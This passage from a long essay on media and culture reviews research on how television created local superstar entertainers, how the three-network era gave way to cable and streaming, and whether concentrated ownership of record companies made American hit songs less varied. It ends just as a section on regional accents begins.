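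| | Power 1 | Power 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal stages | $667 and $333 | $800 and $200 |
| Better act on a stage twice as large | $800 and $200 | $941 and $59 |

The weaker act, on the smaller stage, loses more than two-thirds of its revenue even though it is no worse than before. Real towns may spend more when entertainment gets cheaper, which would soften the loss. Koenig's model allows for this through the price, which falls as large audiences become cheaper to serve. The lower price reduces every act's revenue, while the higher power benefits the best acts most.

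The theory predicts that more performers will reach very high incomes, that the increase will be greatest at the very top, that jobs with middling pay will become scarcer, and that some performers will leave the business. Koenig contrasts it with the more familiar theory that new technology raises the value of skilled workers as a group. The familiar theory does not readily explain why a tiny number of people would come to earn far more than others nearly as skilled, or why anyone would lose a job.

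### Local stars and the licence freeze

Television reached American cities at different times, which makes its effects much easier to separate from those of the war and the boom that followed than if it had reached the whole country at once. The earliest stations mostly had to make their own programmes, because they had no good way to record a show and pictures relayed from other cities were often poor. They filmed live near their own antennas. An entertainer who had played to a few hundred people could now reach an audience at least ten times as large, though only in and around one city.

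One such local star was Korla Pandit, an organist on the Los Angeles station KTLA. He pretended to be Indian, wore a jewelled turban and played exotic music. Readers of a local television magazine voted him the local personality who most deserved national recognition.

Koenig used census records from 1940 to 1970 for actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets. He compared changes in places that gained a television station with changes over the same years in places that did not, so a rise in top incomes that happened everywhere would cancel out. The government had ranked places for stations by fixed characteristics such as population, so the stations did not simply follow local booms in show business.

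Larger cities might still have been developing differently from smaller ones, but a freeze on television licences made it possible to check. In 1948 the FCC discovered that an error in its model of how far signals travelled had left neighbouring stations interfering with one another, so it stopped issuing licences until 1952. Places that were next in line did not get stations as planned. If something other than television had been raising entertainers' incomes in cities of this kind, it should have raised them there too. Koenig found no such rise before, during or after the planned launches. He also found no unusual rise in the incomes of doctors, engineers and managers in the cities that did get stations.

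The launch of a station had the following effects on entertainers, whom Koenig ranked by income among all American workers:

| Rank among all workers | Effect on the number of entertainers |
|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent | Doubled, from 4 to 8 per cent of all entertainers |
| Next 4 per cent | Rose by about half, though the true effect may be zero |
| 90th to 95th percentile | Rose slightly |
| 25th to 90th percentile | Fell |
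| Bottom quarter | Rose |

Koenig calculated these shares from a fixed number of entertainers, because otherwise a town where badly paid performers quit would seem to have gained stars even if nobody's pay had risen.

Employment of entertainers fell by about 13 per cent in places that could receive a television signal, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere between 1 and 25 per cent. Signals reached well beyond the cities where stations filmed, so some towns lost performing jobs without gaining any stars of their own. Film had already caused much larger losses.

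Koenig also considered whether stars had simply moved to the cities with stations. Migration among entertainers hardly changed, and even the largest effect that fits the data would explain only a quarter of the result. Television might also have rewarded different abilities, such as looking good on camera, so he looked up the television stars of 1950 in the 1940 census. About 60 per cent had already been in the top tenth of earners, and fewer than 5 per cent in the bottom tenth. Television therefore mostly promoted people who were already successful, and the trade press complained that it was poaching talent instead of developing its own. This does not settle the dispute between Rosen and Adler, because someone who was well paid in 1940 may have been famous rather than gifted.

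Koenig's last test used the videotape recorder, introduced in 1956, which let stations broadcast good recordings of programmes from elsewhere and gave them less reason to make their own. If live local filming had created the local stars, they should have disappeared along with it. By 1970 entertainers in cities with early stations were no more likely to have top incomes than those elsewhere, once Koenig had allowed for centres of filming such as Los Angeles. Pandit tried to become a national star and failed. By the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at shopping mall openings.

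This is strong evidence for the superstar effect, although it comes from a short period. The 1950 census was the only one between the first television stations and videotape, and it recorded incomes from 1949, when television was very new. An entertainer needed about $8,000 a year to be among the top 1 per cent of earners. The census did not record exact figures for the highest incomes, so Koenig can count stars but cannot measure how much more Milton Berle, the first nationally known television star, earned than a successful organist in Los Angeles.

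### What pay does not measure

Performers' incomes measure how the public's money is divided among them, not how similar their performances are. Pandit's success made performers' pay in Los Angeles more unequal, but his act, in which he played the organ in a jewelled turban, probably did not make the city's entertainment more uniform.

Other evidence does suggest that early television added few new forms, since it relied on established formats and often broadcast vaudeville shows. Koenig thinks television's interest in local events helps explain why entertainers seldom moved between cities, because their shows would not have suited another audience. These are historians' general descriptions, and nobody in his study compared programme content.

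Pay in a single city also cannot show whether that city is becoming more like others. Suppose each of the ten invented towns has five equally popular acts that nobody knows elsewhere. A local station in each town then puts one act on television, and that act takes 60 per cent of the town's audience, leaving the other four with 10 per cent each. Later, videotape lets one national star take the 60 per cent in every town.

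| | Before television | Local live television | After videotape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of acts in each town | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Effective number of acts in the country | 50 | 25 | 2.7 |
| Country's number divided by the town's | 10 | 10 | 1.1 |

Local television halves the effective number of acts in each town but leaves the towns as different from one another as before. Videotape removes most of the difference between towns without changing concentration within them. Koenig's method compares places, so it can detect local stars but not a national star who is equally popular everywhere. The disappearance of his effect after 1956 therefore does not mean that entertainers' pay became more equal. Nationally, their pay became more unequal between 1940 and 1970, which fits the theory, but many other things changed over those thirty years.

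### Three networks and one in three homes

National hits existed before videotape. On 19 January 1953, the heroine of the CBS comedy *I Love Lucy* gave birth to a son. In *Watching TV*, Castleman and Podrazik (1982) count the episode among three events that day that made television synonymous with American popular culture. The programme averaged a rating of about 67 per cent that season, the highest of any series in American television.

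A programme's rating is the percentage of homes with a television that are watching it. Its share is the percentage watching it among homes with the set switched on at the time. If 60 out of 100 homes with a television have the set on and 20 of them are watching a comedy, the comedy has a rating of 20 and a share of 33. Neither figure counts homes without a television. Fewer than half of American homes had one at the beginning of 1953, so in a typical week only about three in ten of all homes were watching *I Love Lucy*.

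The number of networks depended heavily on the number of stations. When the FCC began issuing licences again in 1952, it gave few cities more than three stations on the channels that ordinary sets could receive. The DuMont network, which competed with CBS, NBC and ABC, closed in 1956. ABC nearly closed too. According to Reason's *Box of Babel?*, a magazine article on the growing variety of television, ABC had to share local stations with its larger rivals in some areas. In the 1930s, the Mutual radio network had also been unable to find enough stations.

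From the late 1950s to the end of the 1970s, ABC, CBS and NBC together had more than 95 per cent of prime-time viewing, according to Macmillan's *The Development of Cable*. If they divided 95 per cent equally and many small stations shared the rest, the effective number of channels was about 3.3. Viewing was far less concentrated by programme than by channel, because each network showed a different programme every half-hour or hour.

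According to the ratings company Nielsen (1980), 98 per cent of American homes had a television in the last months of 1979, and the average household kept it on for nearly six and a half hours a day. The most popular regular programme, the CBS news magazine *60 Minutes*, had a rating of 28.8, which meant that about 22 million homes were watching but more than 70 per cent were not. The fifteenth, *The Dukes of Hazzard*, had a rating of 22.1. The leading programmes were close together, and none came near the 67 per cent of *I Love Lucy*. However, *60 Minutes* reached about the same proportion of all American homes as *I Love Lucy* had, because almost everyone now owned a set.

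Single broadcasts could draw much larger audiences. The series *Roots*, about an African American family under slavery, broke ratings records in 1977. More than half of all sets were tuned to the 1980 episode of the soap opera *Dallas* that revealed who had shot its villain, J. R. Ewing. Such evenings were exceptional even then, although people remember the network years partly through them.

The audience was also more divided than it appears from the national totals. Nielsen published separate lists of the top fifteen programmes for men, women, teenagers and children, and only the comedy *Three's Company* appeared on all four. *60 Minutes* was first among men and second among women but was not on the teenagers' or children's lists. Men watched a lot of football, while children preferred *Mork & Mindy*, a comedy about an alien. These differences support Gans's picture of several publics,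 at least by age and sex, although all of them chose from the same three schedules.

Ten of the fifteen most popular programmes with households were situation comedies, probably partly because the networks were quick to imitate one another's hits. But the label covers both *M\*A\*S\*H*, set in an army hospital during the Korean War, and *Alice*, about a waitress in Arizona. Counting situation comedies therefore gives only a rough idea of how alike the programmes were, as counting formats did for radio.

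Advertising influenced which audiences the networks tried to please. In 1970 and 1971 CBS cancelled half a dozen comedies with rural settings or humour, including *The Beverly Hillbillies* and *Hee Haw*. Reason points out that all were among the twenty most popular programmes, but their viewers were too old, too poor and too rural for advertisers. Steiner and Beebe had assumed that broadcasters simply want the largest audience, and the cancellations are a clear exception. They also suggest that the networks' idea of a national audience left some places out.

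Viewers could still watch some programmes the networks had dropped. *Hee Haw*'s producers sold it directly to individual stations, and in November 1979 it had a rating of 11.6, the second highest of any programme sold this way. More than 300 other programmes were available to stations on similar terms. Many had started on the networks, so this trade gave viewers more choice without necessarily making one city's television different from another's.

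### Cable and streaming

Early cable systems extended the networks' reach. They served towns where hills or distance spoiled reception, and they mainly carried the signals of existing stations. This origin still showed in early 1980, when Nielsen found cable in only 9 per cent of homes with a television in the most urban counties. The share was 38 per cent in one class of smaller counties and 71 per cent in Lima, Ohio.

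In the mid-1970s the film channel HBO and a station in Atlanta began sending their signals by satellite to cable systems across the country, and cable became a source of programmes that the networks did not offer. *Broadcast Television* (Levy, Ford-Livene and Levine, 2002), a working paper for the FCC, reports that 14 per cent of homes with a television subscribed to cable in 1975 and more than half did by 1990, and that the number of national cable channels rose from about 70 in 1990 to 287 in 2001.

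The networks' audience shrank quickly. According to Reason, they had over 90 per cent of prime-time viewers in 1980 and 60 per cent in 1990. MacDonald's *One Nation Under Television* (1990) puts the figure slightly higher, at two-thirds, at the end of the decade. If each network had 20 per cent in 1990, the effective number of channels could have been as high as 8.3, depending on how evenly the other channels divided the remaining 40 per cent. The median rating of the top twenty programmes fell more slowly, from 22.8 in 1978 to 18.8 in 1988. The networks' less popular programmes therefore lost a larger share of their viewers than the most popular ones did.

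Macmillan's *Cable Threatens Broadcasting* reports that by the summer of 1997 the main cable channels together had a larger prime-time audience than the broadcast networks. But Levy and colleagues found that in 2002 each major network still had a much larger audience than any single cable channel. By 2012 the original three networks' share of prime-time viewing had dropped below 40 per cent.

Streaming then took viewers from both broadcasting and cable. In May 2025 it had more viewing time than the two combined for the first time, Fortune (2025) reported. The latest figures, for August 2026, come from Rijo (2026), in *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge*, and the figures for a year earlier from MediaPost's *August Nielsens* (2025):

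| Share of time spent with the television | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming | 46.4% | 49.6% |
| Cable | 22.5% | 18.9% |
| Broadcast | 19.1% | 17.5% |

Other uses of the television account for the rest. The broadcast figure is not directly comparable with the networks' old 95 per cent, because it covers the whole day and every over-the-air station. Streaming also includes services that belong to the networks' owners, such as NBC's Peacock, so some network programmes now count as streaming. MediaPost's *Why Nielsen Keeps Publishing 'The Gouge'* (2026) accuses Nielsen of knowingly publishing figures that exaggerate streaming. Nielsen is changing its method and has delayed the figures for later months. A correction could change the exact shares, but only an enormous one would show the networks with anything like their 1970s audience.

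Viewing is also less concentrated among companies. In May 2026 all the channels and services of the four largest, YouTube, Disney, NBCUniversal (with its former cable channels) and Netflix, together had about 40 per cent of viewing time (Nielsen, 2026). YouTube's share reached 15.8 per cent in August, about half that of an average network in the 1970s, but this comparison understates the change. Everyone who watched CBS at nine o'clock on a Monday saw the same programme, unless their local station had replaced it, whereas YouTube's audience at any moment is spread across a vast number of different videos.

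Comparing the leading programmes avoids this problem. According to Nielsen's *TV Usage Kicks Usual Summer Slowdown, Fueled by World Cup and Streaming* (2026), the most-streamed title of July 2026 was the dating show *Love Island USA*. People watched it for 4.9 billion minutes in four weeks, or about 14 minutes for each person in the United States. In late 1979 roughly 23 per cent of adults watched *60 Minutes* for an hour each week, or about 55 minutes per adult over four weeks. Large shared audiences survive mainly for live sport, but even the Kentucky Derby, with over 18 million viewers in May 2026, reached only about 5 per cent of the population.

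### Norm or exception

The network years of American television lasted from the late 1950s to about 1980, less than a third of the medium's history so far. Writers who remember them as a monoculture often treat them as the normal state of mass media. But network radio had been similarly concentrated from the 1930s, so an American born in 1925 could have spent half a century listening to and watching a handful of networks. The United States was not unusual at the time, as Britain had only one television channel until 1955 and two until 1964.

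Radio became more varied just as television became concentrated. The average family's radio listening fell from 4.4 hours a day in 1948 to 2.2 in 1956, as network dramas and comedies moved to television. But the number of American radio stations rose from 973 in 1945 to 4,306 in 1960. According to Reason, stations that could no longer attract a general audience turned to country music, rhythm and blues and, later, rock. A family in 1958 might have watched the same western as its neighbours in the evening and listened to different music during the day. The three networks' share of television viewing therefore overstates how much culture Americans shared.

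The way the network audience broke up suggests that a shortage of channels had held it together. Wirth and Bloch cite four studies that found cable reduced the audiences of ordinary stations. Households that paid for cable may already have liked network programmes less, so comparing them with other households could overstate the effect. Still, people left in large numbers as soon as they had more to choose from, as one would expect if many had been watching the second choices Beebe described.

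But scarce channels only partly explain the three networks' dominance, because most Americans could receive more than three stations well before cable became common. By 1980, 67 per cent of homes with a television could get seven or more, though some of these stations carried the same networks from a neighbouring city and others were public stations with little money. Like the Hollywood studios, the networks could also spread the cost of expensive productions over a national audience. Cable and streaming removed the limit on channels, but a large audience still makes expensive productions easier to fund.

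In the 1950s, critics accused television of making American culture bland and uniform. By the early 1990s, as Reason observes, some were worried that it offered too much variety. The journalist Ken Auletta argued that a mass medium, whatever its faults, "creates a sense of community". The breakup of the network audience gave viewers much more choice, but a neighbour was no longer likely to have seen the same programme the night before.

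## American hit songs since 1948: companies, charts and sound

In 1941 Adorno argued that popular songs hardened into fixed patterns once a few large companies controlled the music business, but his essay lacked data. The American sociologists Richard Peterson and David Berger collected the kind of data it lacked for *Cycles in Symbol Production* (1975), which compared the structure of the record industry with the hits it produced from 1948 to 1973. Popular music suited their study because trade magazines ranked the leading records every week, so they could look up the company and performer behind each hit.

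### Four companies and the weekly Top 10

RCA Victor, Columbia, Decca and Capitol dominated the charts in 1948. They had the best-known performers under contract, could promote songs through network radio and films, and distributed their own records to shops. A small company might discover a good singer but had no easy way to get the singer's records on the air or into shops.

The large companies lost much of this control in the 1950s. Mall (2018), in *Concentration, diversity, and consequences*, reproduces Peterson and Berger's figures for that decade:

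| Weekly Top 10 over the year | 1950 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with at least one hit | 11 | 46 |
| Share of the four largest companies | 76% | 34% |
| Share of the eight largest companies | 97% | 58% |
| Different songs | 66 | 92 |
| Performers who were new to the Top 10 | 39% | 73% |

If the companies within each size group had equal shares, the effective number of companies rose from about 6 to about 21. Hits also spent less time on the chart. Dividing the 520 places in a year of weekly Top 10s by the number of hits gives an average stay of nearly eight weeks in 1950 and less than six in 1959.

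The large companies' share kept falling until about 1962 and had recovered by 1973, while the turnover of hits slowed again. Peterson and Berger concluded that the industry moves in cycles, in which concentration and sameness build up slowly and then a short burst of competition brings variety. Changes in the market came before changes in the music, which counts against the idea that a new taste appeared first and led to the rise of new companies.

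Peterson and Berger also rejected two opposite beliefs about audiences, that companies give people what they want and that people come to want whatever companies give them. The second is close to Adorno and Horkheimer's account, in which audiences learn to demand the formulas they receive. Peterson and Berger argued that many people keep wanting something else and buy few records until a new company supplies it. Record sales fit this account. Americans spent about $213 million on records in 1954, slightly less than in 1947, and about $603 million in 1959. But incomes were also rising, and the long-playing record gave people another reason to buy, so unmet demand may explain only part of the boom.

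The 26 years contain only one burst of competition, and much else changed in the 1950s. A more basic limit is that Peterson and Berger mainly counted songs and performers, so ninety-two songs with the same chords and the same subject would have counted as more diverse than sixty-six very different ones. Their figures show that more companies brought more hits and more newcomers, but testing Adorno's complaint about how alike the songs were requires other evidence.

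### Why 1955?

In *Why 1955?* (1990), Peterson returned to the break and asked why rock and roll took over American popular music so suddenly. He found that several obstacles that had kept such music off the air disappeared within a few years. Two familiar explanations did not satisfy him. One credits a generation of exceptional performers, such as Chuck Berry, Little Richard and Elvis Presley, but musicians had been making similar music since the late 1940s without reaching the national charts. The other credits the teenagers of the baby boom, the surge of births after the Second World War, but the oldest of these children were only nine in 1955.

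Blues and country songwriters had trouble collecting royalties. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) charged broadcasters for playing its members' songs, but it had admitted few writers of blues or country music. When it raised its fees, the broadcasters set up a rival, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), and for most of 1941 the networks refused to play ASCAP songs. BMI needed songs quickly and signed many of the writers ASCAP had neglected. From then on, blues and country songwriters could expect to earn money from radio.

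The 78 rpm disc was heavy and broke easily, so a company needed a careful distribution system to sell it nationally. The 45 rpm single, which RCA introduced in 1949, was small, light and hard to break, so a company with a handful of employees could post copies to disc jockeys across the country. Mall notes that 45s were also cheaper to make and distribute than the other formats, and that young people could afford them.

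Radio changed the most, as stations multiplied and network programmes moved to television. Local stations filled their hours with records, which cost far less than live orchestras. Some adopted the Top 40 format, in which disc jockeys repeated a short list of current hits. Portable transistor radios later let teenagers listen away from their parents. In Beebe's terms, a few networks had offered music that most families would tolerate as a second choice, whereas more stations could now give smaller groups their first choice.

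The networks had also made it harder for Black musicians to reach the general public. Dowd, an American sociologist, analysed the percentage of Black performers on the mainstream charts in each quarter from 1940 to 1990 and found that they did worse while networks dominated radio. They did better after the musicians' union integrated and during periods of intense racial conflict. The effect of the networks is hard to separate from that of segregation, since the networks' dominance and segregation weakened over the same decades.

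Large companies also helped make the breakthrough. "Rock Around the Clock", which reached number one in the summer of 1955, was a Decca record. Later that year RCA bought Presley's contract from Sun Records, a small Memphis company, and sold his music on a scale that Sun could not have managed. Top 40 stations repeated forty records and played few others, so listeners heard the same songs many times a day. But the format made the hits of 1959 more varied than those of 1950, because it replaced them faster and drew on more companies.

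*Why 1955?* is a convincing account of one event, but so many things changed together that nobody can say how much each contributed. The British case gives the argument some support. Britain had no licensed commercial radio until 1973, and its leading record companies also lost ground to smaller ones, but much later.

### When concentration stopped mattering

Eric Rothenbuhler and John Dimmick, whose work Mall describes, extended the analysis to 1980 and again found that the charts were less diverse when the market was more concentrated. The pattern no longer held when Paul Lopes and Robert Burnett, both writing in 1992, repeated the analysis with figures from the 1980s. A handful of large companies had tightened their hold on the market after a recession in record sales between 1979 and 1983, yet the charts had become more diverse.

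Lopes explained this by a change inside the companies. Under what he called the closed system, one head office decided what to record and managed every stage from recording to delivery to the shops. Under the open system, a large company owned many semi-independent labels, each with its own staff and taste, and made deals with small outside labels and producers. The parent company supplied money and distribution. More people could therefore decide to risk recording a new performer, even though fewer companies collected the profits. Rap and new wave, a style of rock with synthesisers, reached large audiences this way.

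A company with several labels has the same reason to make them different as the merged radio companies had for separating their stations' playlists. It can also hold off investing heavily in an unfamiliar style until a small label proves that the style will sell. But it can close or merge its labels at any time, so the variety depends on how the company chooses to organise itself.

In *Cycles in Symbol Production?*, Michael Christianen (1995) thought that part of the disagreement came from differing definitions. He repeated Peterson and Berger's analysis on the Dutch market with different measures of concentration, diversity and innovation, and Mall reports that the result was similar. Christianen also proposed a broader model that included influences other than concentration, because he did not believe the number of companies could explain everything.

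The economist Peter Alexander went further and measured the songs themselves. In 1996 he coded the metre, form, harmony, melodic range and rhythmic accents of American hits, and calculated the entropy of these features:

E = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the proportions of hits with each variant of a feature. E is 0 if every hit has the same form, 1 if two forms are equally common, and 2 if four are equally common. Alexander found that hits were more varied when concentration was moderate than when the market was very concentrated or very competitive. Small companies may imitate one another's successes too, as Steiner had predicted for rival radio stations.

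Dowd (2004), in *Concentration and Diversity Revisited*, tested the closed and open accounts against each other with figures from 1940 to 1990. In the 1940s, when the large companies made most decisions centrally, high concentration reduced the number of new performers and new companies on the charts. As the companies handed decisions to semi-independent labels, this effect weakened, and it had disappeared by the end of the period. Dowd (2000) measured the musical content of hits and found that concentration and musical diversity both increased between 1955 and 1990, and that performers with more control over their own work made the most varied records.

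| Research | What it counts as diversity | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Peterson and Berger | Different songs and new performers in the Top 10 | Lower when concentration is high |
| Lopes, Burnett | Records and performers on the charts | High in the 1980s despite high concentration |
| Alexander | Musical features of hits | Highest at moderate concentration |
| Dowd, 2000 | Musical features of hits | Rose along with concentration |
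| Dowd, 2004 | New performers and new companies | Lower under concentration, unless decisions are decentralised |

The safest conclusion is that concentrated ownership narrowed the charts of the 1940s and early 1950s, when a few head offices also controlled how songs reached the public. In later years, concentration did not necessarily have this effect. Adorno's prediction that large companies would stop song patterns from changing therefore holds at best for companies with that kind of central control.

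### Computers listen to the charts

Alexander had to code songs by hand, which limited how many he could include. By about 2010, software could automatically extract chords, rhythms and timbre (the quality that distinguishes a trumpet from a guitar playing the same note) from recordings. Researchers could now compare thousands of songs, but they reached opposite conclusions.

In 2012 a team in Spain published an analysis of 464,411 recordings of Western popular music from 1955 to 2010. They used software to describe each moment of a recording by its notes, timbre and loudness. The combinations of notes stayed much the same over the decades, but musicians came to move from one combination to the next in fewer ways. The most common timbres became even more common, and recordings grew louder. Newspapers reported the study as scientific proof that modern pop all sounds the same.

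Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015), in *The Evolution of Popular Music*, did not find homogenisation in the American charts. They analysed about 17,000 recordings that appeared on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, between 1960 and 2010. Their software analysed thirty seconds of each song to identify recurring patterns of chords and timbre, such as the dominant seventh chords of blues and jazz, or the near absence of chords in much rap. They described each song as a mixture of these patterns and compared the songs of different years.

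Styles changed quickly around 1964, 1983 and 1991, and more slowly in between. The largest change was in 1991, when rap and related styles spread through the charts. Variety was lowest in the mid-1980s, as drum machines and synthesisers gave many songs a similar sound, and then it recovered. Mauch and colleagues found no steady trend towards sameness over the fifty years. Lopes and Burnett had found high diversity in the 1980s, but they counted records and performers. More performers were having hits, apparently with music that used much the same sounds.

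The musicologist John Covach objected that Mauch and colleagues had made broad claims from narrow data, as Mall recounts. A singles chart leaves out important music that sold mainly on albums, and their results don't cover how companies or radio stations selected songs. Part of the largest revolution, in 1991, could also have come from better counting. That year Billboard stopped telephoning shops for sales estimates and began to use SoundScan, which recorded sales electronically. The old method may have undercounted some genres.

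### Words, and how long hits last

The 1991 change also affects the simplest measure, the number of songs that reach the chart in a year. It was 743 in 1966, 376 in 1990 and 294 in 2002. With a hundred places to fill each week, the average stay lengthened from seven weeks in 1966 to nearly eighteen in 2002. SoundScan cannot explain the whole decline in charting songs, since most of it came before 1991. The number of Top 10 songs also dropped sharply after 1991, which fits Healy's recollection of faster turnover in earlier years. After 2005, when Billboard started to count downloads, the number of charting songs rose again, mainly in the lower places. People could buy any track of a new album separately, so many album tracks entered the chart for a week or two.

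Lyrics give some evidence of growing similarity. An analysis of 27,108 songs in English, 99 per cent of those that charted between 1956 and 2016, scored their mood with a list of about a thousand words rated from 1 to 9, on which "love" scores 8.72 and "suicide" 1.25. Songs became gloomier on average, and the differences in mood between them slowly shrank. But the number of words in a song roughly doubled between 1960 and 1994, and because a song's score is an average over its words, scores vary less between songs when lyrics are longer. Longer lyrics could therefore have produced some of this convergence without any change in what people sang about.

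A second measure, the proportion of different words in a random sample of 75 from each song's lyrics, avoids that problem. By this measure, the typical lyric's vocabulary became richer from about 1990, when rap became common on the charts. Songs nevertheless became slightly more alike in the richness of their vocabulary. The differences between them grew and shrank in waves of about twenty years, which makes their long-term decline harder to judge.

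In *Trajectories and Revolutions in Popular Melody* (2024), Madeline Hamilton and Marcus Pearce examined the vocal melodies of the five biggest American hits of each year since 1950. They found that rhythms and patterns of pitch became less complex, with the sharpest changes around 1975 and 2000. Simpler melodies are not necessarily more alike, however, since two nursery rhymes can both be simple and have very different tunes. Five songs a year are also a very small sample of what people heard.

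### Why the measurements disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of songs. The Spanish team used a large general collection of recordings, while Mauch and colleagues used only hits. Negro, Kovács and Carroll (2022) compared the two kinds of sample in *Bustin’ Out*, measuring variety in 125,340 albums from 1967 to 2017. Albums on the Billboard chart followed a different pattern from albums in general. Researchers had debated the connection between diversity and the structure of the industry for three decades, but it disappeared once the study looked beyond the bestsellers. Companies may have influenced which records became hits more than which records were made.

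Genres also moved in different directions. Negro and colleagues found that blues, jazz and pop-rock became less varied, while most other genres became more so. A chart can gain variety even when every genre on it becomes more uniform. Suppose that all the songs on a chart belong to one style, with an average tempo of 110 beats a minute and a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 20. Later the chart is half ballads at about 80 beats and half dance music at about 140, with a standard deviation of only 5 in each group. The total variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance between them:

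5² + 30² = 925

The standard deviation of the chart's tempos is about 30, so they are more spread out than before, although a fan of either style hears songs that are far more alike. A rock listener who complains of sameness and a historian who finds growing variety in the charts can both be right.

The choice of features matters as much, because lyrics can converge while sounds diverge. In *Feature-Based Structures of Opportunity*, Kim and Askin (2024) analysed the lyrics of 22,319 songs from the Hot 100 between 1958 and 2016, along with eleven features of their sound, such as tempo and key. New genres, and new combinations of genres, appeared more often after periods in which songs were similar in either words or sound but varied in the other. They argue that uniformity gives musicians something to depart from, while variety is a sign that audiences will accept a departure. An unusual song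 is too risky when all songs are alike, and it is hard to stand out when they all differ.

Kim and Askin controlled for concentration in the record industry and other likely causes, and they found the same pattern in more than 1.5 million tracks from outside the chart. The timing still does not prove that earlier songs caused the new genres. If Kim and Askin are right, sameness on one dimension may be a stage in a cycle, much as Peterson and Berger thought, and the songs help to drive that cycle.

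Concentration among performers seems to have had only a small effect on how they made songs. *Strategic behavior, artistic integrity, and tradeoffs in popular music* (2024) compares the four leading artists' share of the chart with the length of hits from 1952 to 1989. When that share was larger, number-one songs were longer and the other songs in the Top 10 were shorter. The paper found no evidence that top artists changed their songs to sell more.

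*What Makes Popular Culture Popular?*, Askin and Mauskapf's study of nearly 27,000 songs from the Hot 100, gives some support to Adorno's idea of the familiar song with one distinguishing feature. Songs that sounded very similar to their recent competitors tended to do worse, and the most successful ones were slightly different. Songwriters therefore have good reason to stay close to the current pattern without copying it, whoever owns the record companies. The study covers only songs that reached the chart, so it cannot show how many unusual songs never did.

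### The same 48 songs in eight worlds

Researchers use charts to find out what sold, but charts may also influence what people buy. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this effect in their *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They set up a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people, many of them teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download them free.

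The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. In the independent group, people saw only the names of the songs and bands. In the other eight, which the researchers called worlds, they also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads. Any difference between the final charts must therefore have come from chance and from people following one another.

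Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Inequality increased further in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs by popularity instead of scattering them over the screen. Success also became less predictable. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the independent group's top five had only about an even chance of finishing in a world's top five. The best-liked songs rarely did badly and the least-liked rarely did well, but those in between could finish almost anywhere.

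These results bear on the dispute between Rosen and Adler over whether stars owe their success to talent. If the independent group's choices are a fair measure of appeal, appeal set only loose limits on how well a song did, and early luck had a large effect within those limits. In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed visitors a chart with the order of popularity reversed. Many unpopular songs gained from their false rankings, as Adorno's account of plugging would predict, although the best-liked songs gradually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs in total, which suggests that the false chart reduced their interest in music generally.

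The experiment's eight worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, but they ended with different hits because each followed its own chart. Separate local charts could therefore give places with the same tastes different hits, while a single national chart would push every place towards the same hit, as videotape did in the example of the ten towns.

Music Lab was much simpler than the real market. People spent a few minutes there, chose among unknown bands and paid nothing. They had no friends on the site to impress and did not hear the songs again on the radio the next day. Stronger social pressure might make success in the real market even more unequal, while firm tastes and familiar performers might limit that inequality.

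### Streaming

Digital distribution at first made sales less concentrated. After 2000 the number of new albums released each year rose sharply, because independent labels and musicians could sell recordings without pressing discs, and by 2010 the top albums had a smaller share of sales. Meanwhile, mergers had reduced the six large groups of the 1980s to three by 2012: Universal, Sony and Warner. These three had about 85 per cent of the American recording business, so the effective number of companies was at most slightly above four.

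Listeners to a streaming service can choose among tens of millions of songs at no extra cost, but most have hardly any audience. Luminate, which supplies Billboard's data, counted 184 million tracks on streaming services in 2023, and about 86 per cent of them had no more than 1,000 plays that year. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reported in 2022 that the top 0.4 per cent of artists received more than 60 per cent of streams.

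Such percentages exaggerate the narrowing of what people hear. If a streaming service has a hundred equally popular songs, the top 10 per cent get 10 per cent of the plays. If musicians then upload 900 more songs that nobody plays, the top 10 per cent get all the plays, although listeners hear the same songs as before. The effective number of songs is 100 in both cases. The British regulator put the number of artists on streaming services at about 400,000 in 2020, so the top 0.4 per cent would be some 1,600 artists. Even a keen listener could not follow that many, and a record shop in 1950 would have stocked far fewer.

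The same market can thus look both fragmented and concentrated. MIDiA Research's *Atomised concentration* describes large record companies losing market share, measured by who distributes the music, while small independent musicians find it harder than ever to build a big audience. The lost share has been split among a very large number of people, each with little of it.

Stars can also fill more of a chart than they could when a company had to issue each single on its own disc. Taylor Swift released an album in April 2024 whose tracks took the top fourteen places on the Hot 100 in a single week. By Peterson and Berger's method, that week's Top 10 contained ten new songs by one established performer.

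## Regional accents in the age of radio and television

Accents are good evidence of variety between places because people produce their own, whereas they buy songs and programmes ready-made. Many people expected broadcasting to reduce this variety. As the Glasgow linguist Jane Stuart-Smith points out, radio and then television let very large numbers of dialect speakers hear the standard language at home. In 1997 the Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. Drifting Apart, in So Many Words*, recalled the prediction that television would leave Americans "chattering like so many weather announcers".

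William Labov, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded that the dialects of large American cities differed more from one another than they had 50 or 100 years earlier. He accepted that rural dialects were gradually weakening and that some regional words were disappearing. His evidence came from a national telephone survey that had reached 607 people by June 1997, all of whom had grown up in the place whose speech they represented.

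Another linguist, William Stewart of the City University of New York, disagreed entirely. He came from Hawaii, yet he told the reporter, who was 2,500 miles away, that the two of them talked just alike. He said anyone could have told where the delegates to the Continental Congress of the 1770s came from by listening to them. Stewart thought American dialects had been fading since the First World War, as the middle class grew and people moved around more.

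Labov and Stewart were partly describing different people. A survey of locals leaves out those who moved away and lost their accents. The accents of Chicago and Philadelphia natives could have been diverging while a rising number of Americans belonged to neither group and sounded much alike.

### Six vowels around the Great Lakes

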